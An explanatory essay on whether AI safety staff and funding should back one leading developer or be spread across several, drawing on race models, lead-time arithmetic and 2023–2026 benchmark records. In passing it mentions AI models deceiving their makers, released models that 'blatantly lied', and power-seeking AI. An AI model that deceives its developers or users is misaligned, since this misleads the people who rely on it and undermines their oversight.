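# Should AI safety efforts back a single leading developer when no one knows who will lead?

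## What it means to bet on one developer

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, whether because people misuse it or because it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A handful of companies build the most advanced systems, and the people who want those systems to be safe have limited staff, money and influence. They can commit most of these resources to the company they expect to lead, or spread them across several companies and across institutes and charities that don't build such systems. The choice is harder because no one knows which company will lead in five or ten years.

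A foundation with a fixed budget faces this choice, and so do a hundred safety researchers deciding where to work. A hundred people would matter because the field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people work full-time in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. It put 40 of the technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These are rough guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and some readers thought the company figures were too low. Even if the true company figures were twice as high, a hundred newcomers would more than double the technical safety staff of whichever of the three they joined. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) used a rough estimate of company staffing to suggest that the people concerned with safety might fit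 on a single transatlantic flight.

### The developers and the outside bodies

A *developer* is an organisation that trains its own advanced AI models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Seven people who left OpenAI, partly over differences about safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude models and listed its shares on the stock market in late 2026. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models; Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes Muse; and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally in a Hindi newspaper, lists 44 models that four of these companies released in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. The tally shows that several developers are competing, though it doesn't measure the quality of their models.

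An *outside body* does safety work without training frontier models, the most capable models currently possible. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models built by others. It had 50 technical staff in the 2025 count, more than any developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its American counterpart. METR and Apollo Research are non-profits that design tests for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, another non-profit, studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their intentions. University groups at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and elsewhere do technical research, while think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI work on policy.

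### What can be placed, and how easily it moves

*Safety effort* is the staff, money, political support and public endorsement that people concerned with AI risk can direct. *Concentration* means placing most of it with one developer, and *diversification* means spreading it across several developers, or across developers and outside bodies. Some of these resources are much easier to redirect than others once committed.

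Researchers often change employers, though leaving a developer can be difficult. Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK institute, and Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to a non-profit and then to the American government's institute. But *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how pay packages that reward staying keep some people in a job longer than they think right. It also reports that until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company. Researchers who leave also cannot take confidential knowledge or internal tools with them.

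Backers can easily redirect only future funding. A funder can decline to renew a grant but cannot recover what the recipient has spent. An investor can sell shares, more easily if the company is publicly listed, but the company keeps the capital it raised. Owning shares also gives an investor a reason to want the developer to prosper. Carlsmith (2025) accepted Anthropic equity but acknowledged in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that it creates a real conflict of interest for anyone who influences trade-offs between safety and commercial success.

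Political support takes even longer to redirect. If campaigners win a law that happens to suit one developer, the law remains in force after they change their minds about the company. Endorsements are also awkward to withdraw, though they are easy to give, even unintentionally. Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic would signal more approval of the company than he felt, and he published his reservations partly for that reason. People can withdraw support publicly, as Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, did when he announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. But people who took jobs because of an earlier endorsement do not necessarily leave when the endorser does.

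Much safety effort moves slowly between developers, or leaves something behind when it moves, so deciding where to place it now is partly a prediction about conditions years ahead. If all of it could move overnight without loss, there would be little to decide, because the people directing it could back whichever developer was in front and switch when another overtook it.

### Three bets in one

Someone who backs a single developer is predicting that this developer will lead when the dangerous systems are built, that it will still be careful at that point, and that effort placed there will change what it does. The policy pays off as intended only if all of this holds. Suppose the chance of the developer leading is 0.5, the chance of its being careful, given that it leads, is 0.6, and the chance that the effort makes a difference, given both, is 0.5. Then

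0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

or a little under one in six. The numbers are illustrative and no survey or model stands behind them. What they bring out is that someone can think each prediction at least as likely as not and still hold a policy that will probably miss its aim.

A developer *leads* when it is ahead of all others on a stated measure, such as model capability or computing power. In late 2026, who led depended on the measure and on the observer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November that a Claude model had passed a Gemini model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent score for AI models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put Anthropic and OpenAI level on model scores and called the frontier a two-horse race. Eight days later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned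 AI into a two-horse race*, used the same phrase under a photograph of the heads of Anthropic and Google, and described OpenAI as caught in a valuation trap.

Revenue gives another ranking. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026), Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, nearly $11 billion more than OpenAI. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, replied that the volume of text a company's models process is a better guide to long-term leadership than sales. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he may be right. Informed people cannot agree on who is ahead today, so a probability of 0.5 that one named developer will be ahead at some unknown later date seems high.

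The figure for care is a conditional probability. It measures how likely the developer is to be careful if it leads, which may differ from how careful it seems now. A company might get ahead by testing less and releasing sooner. If it would be careful in 60 per cent of all futures but in only 40 per cent of those in which it leads, the product falls from 0.15 to 0.10. But a comfortable lead might also give a company more room for caution. 80,000 Hours expects shared commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, on resigning, complained that OpenAI and Anthropic both cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. This is one man's judgement, though he had seen both companies from the inside.

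Influence is the hardest of the three to estimate. According to 80,000 Hours, work inside a developer may achieve more because staff there have stronger models, more computing power and better information than outsiders, and are close to the people who decide on releases. But a developer that would have been careful anyway has less need of the extra hundred researchers, so a high estimate for care can mean a lower one for influence. The two estimates also overlap, because some people join a company to make it more careful. Their work might raise the chance that it is careful, so simply multiplying the estimates understates what they could achieve.

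When Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, it planned to review later whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, whether the two organisations still agreed about risk, and whether the partnership had made any concrete difference.

If the product is 0.15, the chance that AI turns out safe may be higher than 15 per cent, because other people's work may succeed and a developer that never leads can still publish methods that the leader adopts. A low product is also not enough to rule out concentrating on one developer, since rival developers' products may be lower. Whether effort should go to the developer with the highest product or be spread across several depends on further assumptions.

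### The argument for spreading

Those assumptions can be set out as four premises.

1. Nobody can say with confidence which developer will lead when the dangerous systems are built.
2. Safety work done at one developer helps the others only in part.
3. Each further unit of effort in one place adds less than the unit before it.
4. Spreading effort does not cost more than it gains.

If all four premises hold, spreading safety effort across developers does more good in expectation than concentrating it on the developer most likely to lead. The argument depends on all four, and each is open to dispute.

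Uncertainty about who will lead is not enough reason to spread safety researchers across developers. Suppose one developer has a 60 per cent chance of leading and its only rival has 40 per cent, and each researcher contributes one unit of benefit if they work at the eventual leader and none otherwise. Placing a hundred researchers at the favourite yields 60 units in expectation, while splitting them evenly yields 50, so under these assumptions all of them should go to the favourite.

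Some people would dispute that the leader is so uncertain. If computing power decides who leads, the leader may be fairly predictable. Xu, in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, observed that Google DeepMind owns a great deal of computing power, whereas Anthropic rents it from companies that might one day prefer to compete with it. That would be an argument for backing Google DeepMind, not Anthropic, where Xu thought safety researchers were crowding.

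*Transfer* is the share of the benefit from one developer's safety work that reaches other developers. If transfer were complete, it would hardly matter where the work was done, since a method discovered at Anthropic would protect a system built at Google equally well. There is some evidence of transfer. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules tying safeguards to the capabilities of its models, seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within the following year. A *race to the top* is competition in which developers copy or outdo one another's safety practices. But transfer depends on what companies let their staff publish. In *Career Update*, Carlini explained that he was leaving Google DeepMind because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He then joined Anthropic, and Willison (2025)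 quotes his reasoning that "no one organization will be able to figure everything out by themselves".

Uncertainty about who will lead favours spreading effort across developers because of *diminishing returns*. Researchers do the most useful tasks first, so the hundredth researcher at a company has less useful work left than the tenth. In a small team, returns can instead increase as people join. A reader who replied to Xu suggested that strong researchers gain more from one another when more of them work in one place. A safety team may also need a *critical mass* of effort, below which it achieves little. If so, five people at each of twenty organisations might accomplish less than a hundred at one.

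The premise about costs also covers the other drawbacks of spreading. Some researchers would join companies where they have little say, or would lend respectability to a company that does not deserve it. Another reader replying to Xu doubted that anyone could still change Google DeepMind's culture and thought it better to make Anthropic the one good developer; a third reader answered that people underrate Google DeepMind on safety. The gains from spreading can also be smaller than they look. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* warns that one AI company's employees could become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee that company. A funder who backed Anthropic and several such overseers would be making fewer independent bets than the number of recipients suggests.

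If AI safety is a *weakest-link problem*, one in which the outcome depends on the least careful participant, then the leader is not the only developer that matters, although both sides of this argument tend to assume it is. A careful leader would then offer protection only until its rivals could build the same dangerous system, so much would depend on its *lead time*, which is how long the nearest rival needs to reach the leader's present capability.

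### Backing one developer is not merging them

A separate debate, easily confused with this one because the vocabulary is similar, is about whether to centralise AI development itself, for instance by merging the western companies into one national or international project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines that question. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of work. A single project would probably reduce racing between western companies, but China might speed up in response. The project might be harder to steal from, but it might also provoke more serious attempts at theft. It would also put enormous power in few hands, which is why Forethought judges centralisation "probably net bad", though it calls the whole matter very uncertain.

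Little of this helps decide where a hundred researchers should work. If they all join Anthropic, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the others carry on as before, and the number of organisations able to build powerful AI stays the same. Whom to back does affect whether projects merge if the backing is strong enough to help one developer pull away from the rest or absorb them; 80,000 Hours includes acquiring or merging with other projects among the things a responsible leader might do. Otherwise, the two questions can be answered separately. A funder might fear a single merged project and still send every researcher it supports to one company, or welcome the merger but want most safety staff to work outside it, where the project's managers could not dismiss them.

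## The case for backing one careful leader

People who favor spreading safety effort across developers assume that it does much the same kind of good wherever it goes. Supporters of backing a single careful leader think instead that a developer that is both careful and ahead could do things that several followers could not. If so, backing one developer may be worthwhile even when the chance of picking the right one is low.

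Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a version of this case in 2023 in a list of measures against an AI catastrophe. The list included research on *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), safety standards with monitoring, better protection of models against theft, and help for AI companies that are both successful and careful. He knew many of his readers thought helping such companies was harmful. His argument rests on four claims.

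1. A developer can stay competitive while worrying much more about alignment than its rivals do.
2. If it gets several months ahead, it can use that time for safety work that nobody else is able to do.
3. Outsiders can judge well enough which developers are careful.
4. Helping a careful developer need not speed up AI by much.

Karnofsky thought that even a careful developer that was only moderately competitive could improve the odds a little. The large gain would come if that developer led. A leader with the first AI systems of roughly human ability could set many of them to work on alignment. If that proved impossible, it could use them to look for dangers and produce strong demonstrations of any it found. He thought that one convincing demonstration of a model deceiving its makers could greatly strengthen the case for standards, so the leader's work might influence regulators as well as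 engineers.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on merging western projects, argued in the discussion beneath it that if one company shows it can develop advanced AI safely and still compete, its rivals can no longer claim that caution would stop them from competing.

Karnofsky based the third claim on the common opinion about which companies behave better, which he considered neither worthless nor wildly wrong. He based the fourth on the view that most people building AI don't share the worry about catastrophe and would keep building it whether or not the worried people stayed away.

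*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to slow the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. A company far behind could have made the same call without giving anything up, but it would have had little effect. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

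Karnofsky called support for AI companies the trickiest item on his list and the one with the greatest potential for harm. A developer can do almost unlimited damage, and its leaders can give few reliable signs beforehand that they won't. Until AI systems become truly dangerous, any company can argue that it must raise money and move fast now to do good later, so a careful company and a careless one may behave alike for years. He saw no failsafe way to decide how far to trust either.

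Karnofsky also had a personal stake, since his wife, a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He disclosed the equity only after a reader objected that her job title revealed little, and he declined to give the amount. The reader replied that the amount mattered because tens of billions of dollars might bias someone more than one billion would. Karnofsky accepted that the connection might affect his views but warned against inferring particular opinions from it. The conflict matters most for the third claim, because readers can check the reasoning about lead time themselves but have to take his impression of which companies deserve trust largely on his word.

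Karnofsky thought each item on his list could improve the odds even if the others went badly, which is a reason to fund several of them. He did not recommend putting most safety effort into one company. His case supports doing that only if a careful developer's lead is worth more than whatever else the same effort could achieve.

### How much time a lead buys

Carl Shulman, in a comment that Karnofsky quoted, gave a rough way of converting an advantage in resources into time. Suppose the computing power effectively available to each developer grows fourfold every year. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's resources then reaches the leader's present level in two years. Shulman was writing about companies that evade regulation, but the sum works for any follower. If the leader has k times its rival's resources, its lead time in years is

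ln k ÷ ln 4

A leader with one and a half times its rival's resources is about three and a half months ahead. Twice the resources gives a six-month lead, and four times gives a year. A developer relying on computing power alone would therefore need twice as much as its nearest rival to lead by six months. Faster growth shortens all these leads, and Shulman thought growth might accelerate as AI became more capable.

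Whether six months is enough depends on what the leader can do in that time. Karnofsky accepted that only months might separate AI of roughly human ability from something far more capable, but thought that large numbers of AI researchers could get a lot done in those months. A reader who replied to Forethought was much less hopeful, arguing that a head start doesn't help much if one company builds an aligned system and another builds a misaligned one three months later.

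The value of a lead depends on how the leader uses the time. A leader that spends three months making only its own system safe does not remove the danger from the next company's system. If it finds a safety method cheap enough for the next company to adopt, or evidence alarming enough to make a government act, the benefit outlasts the lead. The lead-time argument therefore depends on results spreading beyond the company that produced them, almost as much as the argument for working at several developers does.

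Theft can also wipe out a lead. If a leader is six months ahead but has a one-in-three chance of immediately losing its model to a rival, its expected lead is only four months. A developer also has to know that it is ahead. Forethought expects a larger lead to reduce the incentive to race, but notes that this is more likely if the perceived lead matches the real one. The rankings of late 2026 are in dispute, so a company could be several months ahead and still behave as though it had no lead.

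### Whether the leader would slow down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster.

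Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the best team wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could draw level only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, for an expected value of 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so it gains nothing by racing harder. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would benefit from reducing its safety enough to overtake.

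So a bigger lead increases safety, as Karnofsky supposed. But all the teams in this model have the same motives, and the leader is careful only because it is far enough ahead. The result supports helping whichever team is already ahead and gives no special reason to choose the team with the best character.

The number of teams also affects the risk. With μ and e both set at 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Halving the enmity (e) lowers these to 42 and 67 per cent. The figures are too artificial to use as forecasts, and adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. It can make the outcome safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win.

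Everything in that model happens at once, so nobody can slow down and see how a rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this by having two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. The safety threshold, their term for the level of capability the world can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a firm's full speed. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, and the risk does not fall as that firm moves further past it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

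A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability grows, with α larger than β. Development costs nothing. The firms count only their own lost profits from a disaster and ignore the harm to everyone else. Their choices depend on the *effective hazard*, which is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk.

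| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race; keeping pace with safety cannot last |
| Between the two values | Either racing or keeping pace can be stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace is stable and permanent racing is not |

Both cut-offs come from comparing the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down with the danger it avoids. If both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but is hurt less by its rival's, so its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α. The danger may therefore be great enough to make slowing down together worthwhile but too small to make either firm slow down alone.

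Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the hazard is a constant 0.3 beyond the threshold. If safety advances at half of full racing speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. If it advances at nine-tenths of full racing speed, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and permanent racing is no longer stable. Faster safety progress therefore gives even selfish firms more reason to restrain themselves. But both firms share the threshold, so it doesn't matter where the safety work takes place. This part of the model supports safety research in general but gives no reason to concentrate it at one developer.

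In the model, the leader pauses only if safety hasn't fallen too far behind and it expects restraint after the pause. If safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to race on and accept the risk, because it would lose too much by waiting. When it does pause, the follower usually keeps racing until it catches up, so the leader can use its lead to pause only once. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the rival never slows down. Slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so the leader doesn't slow down.

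Backing a careful company could help. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint is easier to sustain when firms care about losses to society as well as to themselves. But the two firms in their model have identical motives, so it doesn't show whether one conscientious firm is enough. Since February 2026, Anthropic has made any pause depend on having a significant lead.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new models stay hidden until release. A firm can then race unseen and build a lasting advantage before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, firms keep holding back only if rivals would discover racing quickly, and an independent evaluator working inside the companies could shorten that delay.

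Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about openness. In their model, teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. The conclusions differ because their teams choose only once, and learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Developers in 2026 watch each other's releases and respond over months, so the newer model seems closer to their situation on this point. If so, outside evaluators may influence a leader's willingness to slow down as much as the number of safety researchers it employs does.

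### How helping the more careful developer can backfire

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that helping a developer often does not make disaster less likely, even when that developer really is more careful than its rivals.

In their model each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. Two equations describe what the computing power produces:

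performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, while α and β (unrelated to those in Fudenberg and Koh's model) measure how quickly results grow with spending. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Safety is the odds of avoiding disaster, so a value of 4 means a four-in-five chance. The winner receives a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms every developer. An outsider who cares about safety can make computing power cheaper for any developer.

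Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer, letting each developer adjust to the other until neither wanted to change. Their conclusions held across the many values they tested, but they did not prove them mathematically.

They found that a large enough subsidy to one developer, whichever it is, makes the risk of disaster as small as one likes. Its rivals become practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer can shift its attention from performance to safety. Unless θ is low, however, a smaller subsidy can increase the risk. The result also requires that developers value performance only as a way to win. A company that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake would keep pursuing performance after its rivals had dropped out.

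If an outsider gives the careful developer a smaller subsidy, its rival falls behind and cuts safety to keep up. The careful developer may become safer, but not always by enough to compensate. Some invented numbers illustrate how this can happen when only the winner can cause a disaster.

| Situation | Chance the careful developer wins | Disaster risk if it wins | Disaster risk if its rival wins | Overall risk |
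|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Modest support, no reaction | 60% | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| Modest support, rival cuts corners | 60% | 8% | 40% | 20.8% |
| Overwhelming support | 95% | 2% | 50% | 4.4% |

Modest support for the careful developer raises the overall risk once its rival reacts, though it looks helpful if the rival's behaviour is assumed to stay fixed. Overwhelming support lowers the risk even though it makes the rival more reckless, because the rival almost never wins.

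The results also depend on what makes a developer careful. Jensen and colleagues first defined a careful developer as one that thinks safety is hard to achieve. In this version, one developer had the correct belief about A and the other overestimated it. When the two beliefs were fairly close, helping the overconfident developer was sometimes safer. When they were far enough apart, helping the careful one was safer regardless of the other parameter values. A developer that thinks safety takes almost no effort presumably does very little safety work already, so it has little left to cut.

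The case for backing one careful leader holds only if the race's winner alone can cause a disaster. Suppose instead that every developer can cause one, and that a careful developer has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and its rival 70 per cent. The chance that both avoid it is 63 per cent. If supporting the careful developer lowers its rival's chance to 60 per cent, the combined chance cannot exceed 60 per cent, even if the careful developer becomes perfectly safe.

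Jensen and colleagues then defined the careful developer differently, as the one that fears disaster more. Under many of the values they tested, it was better to help the less careful one. That developer is more tempted to cut corners under pressure, and a comfortable lead removes the temptation. Its more fearful rival won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. In one example, where one developer thought disaster twice as bad as the other did, helping the less fearful one was safer at every value of θ. When they made safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, helping the more fearful one was better at high values of θ.

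These findings complicate the choice between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The heads of all three say that AI is dangerous and have backed the call to slow down, so the differences between them may be moderate, and the model gives less support for taking sides in that case. The case is stronger against a developer that dismisses the danger altogether. The problem also wouldn't apply to a developer that cared only about safety, since everyone in the model values safety only as a way of protecting the prize.

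Safety funders cannot provide enough support to give one developer a decisive lead. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI would be less than a thousandth of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. A government could provide far more through contracts or subsidised computing power, so political support is the form of safety effort most likely to create such a lead.

Success on that scale would bring its own dangers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, accept that a dominant company may give more weight to safety risks, because competition pushes companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. But if much of the economy relies on one company's model, a fault in it could cause damage across the economy at once. Such a company is also better placed to influence its regulators.

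Forethought suggests requiring a leading developer to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one. If the computing power used in training grows fourfold a year, a tenfold gap equals about 20 months of growth, so the rule would still allow the lead of several months that Karnofsky had in mind.

### One responsible project or one careless one

The arithmetic about rivals leads to a wider disagreement, which readers of Forethought's note debated at length. One reader compared building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are safe and some are catastrophic, and every additional project means more draws. If each project carries a 5 per cent risk, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent with one project, about 14 per cent with three and about 26 per cent with six. The reader thought a good draw could not make up for a bad one, because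 destroying things is easier than protecting them.

Davidson replied that one good project might make the others safer. It could find a way to align powerful systems and share it, prove by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or work out safe practices that are commercially viable. The reader guessed that the shared solution, if achieved, would have a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for the experimental proof and 20 per cent for the safe practices. But sharing the solution would mean giving valuable secrets to competitors, and the reader doubted that companies would do so.

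They also disagreed about what customers would choose. Davidson expected people to prefer an aligned AI out of self-interest, which would give careful companies a commercial advantage. The reader pointed out that a dangerous system may behave well in everyday use, so customers would have little evidence of the danger. Later the reader reported that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that people, including the reader, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was slight evidence against his view.

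Overall, he judged that one good project matters more now and for the next few years, but that the balance could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. His timing seems right to me, but it creates a problem for concentrating support on one developer. The large benefits of a lead come late, when AI can do alignment research by itself, and it may not be long after that before AI can design such weapons.

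Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, offer some support for Davidson's side. They simulated populations of developers that either always follow safety precautions or never do. Ignoring precautions saves money and speeds up development, but risks a disaster that wipes out the gains. If ignoring them makes a developer one and a half times as fast and the prize is near, unsafe development tends to spread when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, even though everyone would be better off with safe development.

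In simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues, unsafe behaviour became much rarer when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. The problem remained when every developer competed with every other, or when each had the same small number of neighbours. They concluded that regulators might move a whole population towards safety by acting on an influential minority. However, the simulations involved at least a hundred developers. Only a handful are at the frontier of AI, and nearly all of them compete directly with one another, which is closer to the conditions where unsafe behaviour persisted.

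If the urn comparison is the better one, it doesn't favour backing a careful leader. Backing one developer doesn't change the number of draws, so it can help only by making individual draws safer. Suppose a careful developer carries a 2 per cent risk and a careless one 10 per cent, for a combined risk of 11.8 per cent. Halving the careful developer's risk lowers the combined risk to 10.9 per cent, while halving the careless one's lowers it to 6.9 per cent. Safety researchers would therefore do more good at the careless company, provided it let them do their work.

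### The racing cost of spreading

Spreading support can also make a race worse. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, anything that brings the second team closer to the first makes the leader less careful. A funder who gives money to both the leader and its nearest rival, hoping to make each more careful, may narrow the gap that allowed the leader to be careful. Funding can also keep a struggling developer in the race, which adds a competitor. Davidson came to think that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

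Supporting all developers equally is not inherently safer. Jensen and colleagues found that making computing power cheaper for identical developers reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α ÷ β. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, a developer that doubles its spending on both performance and safety lowers its odds of avoiding disaster by about 29 per cent, because the more capable system is so much harder to control. If θ is 0.5 instead, the same doubling improves the odds by about 19 per cent.

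Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. It could even be low in markets where customers refuse unsafe products, as Jensen and colleagues suggest they might with self-driving cars. If θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is safer, because a developer that is far behind is under the most pressure to cut corners.

How much this matters depends on what the backer spreads among developers. Money, computing power and public endorsement all help a developer build more capable systems, and a careless developer can use them as easily as a careful one. Safety researchers contribute less directly to the race, since their work raises A in the model, so each unit of safety takes fewer resources. But a developer that needs fewer resources for safety may decide to devote less to it, and one that receives outside funding for its safety team can move its own money to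 capabilities. A funder who wants to work with several developers can limit the damage by paying for research that they would not otherwise have done and that does little to make their models more powerful.

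## How long a lead lasts

The case for backing a careful leader requires that developer to be ahead at the right time. If a company leads in 2026 but is third by the time AI can do alignment research on its own, its backers get few of the benefits Karnofsky described. So it matters how often the lead changes, which depends on how people define a lead.

### Four kinds of lead

Most claims that a company is ahead refer to its released models, but a company can also lead in unreleased models, computing power or money. In late 2026, different companies led on these measures.

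Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, had the top overall score among released models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74, with a score of 65. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led until then. In September, Artificial Analysis had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53, so three companies held or shared first place within about three months. Artificial Analysis was replacing its index in stages, so the 53 and the 65 may not be on the same scale.

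An overall score also hides differences between tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these results, in per cent, for the newest models of early November:

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 51.4 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6 | 68.1 | 64.8 |

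Later that month OpenAI released a model that it calls its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model took first place on the scientific test and beat Fable 5.2 on another test at a twentieth of the cost. Both sets of results come from coverage of product launches, and companies tend to publicise the tests they do well on.

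Outsiders know much less about unreleased models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but the public gets the version with strong safeguards and organisations must apply for the other. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing. A developer can also use a model for its own research well before anyone outside hears of it. The company with the best public scores may therefore be behind in the models that matter most for the next round of development.

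Google is ahead in the computing power it owns. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Google's custom chips alone match almost 4 million H100s, an Nvidia processor used as the usual unit of comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. But Google rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's computing power. Google could in principle roughly double its laboratory's computing power by giving it everything, at great cost to the rest of its business. By Shulman's calculation, a doubling is worth six months.

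Anthropic's revenue was well ahead of OpenAI's in the first nine months of 2026, though Google DeepMind's parent company earns far more than either. Someone who wanted to back the leader that November could have argued for Anthropic based on its revenue and overall model score, for Google based on its chips, or for OpenAI based on the newest test results.

### The record since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score per model, covers released models over a longer period. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top score, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI found that they held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, at 98 days.

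The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but this counts every change of model, including those within one company. According to the list of record models in a later edition of Epoch AI's index, OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of the 17 cases, so the leading company changed nine times. The scores in an earlier edition give ten changes. In that edition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took the record on 5 February 2026 and OpenAI regained it with a model released the same day, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the last record-holder in the later edition, fell just short of first place. The website Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, counted 12 changes of company by the time the record had reached 174 points.

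The release dates in the later edition also show how long each company was in front between 29 February 2024, when GPT-4 lost its place, and 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record:

| Company | Spells in first place | Total days | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 668 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 124 | 15% |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 5% |

OpenAI lost the top place to a rival four times before June 2026, and each time it took the place back from that rival. Someone who backed OpenAI throughout would have backed the leader on four days out of five. The seven-week median therefore makes the contest look more open than it was, at least over these two years.

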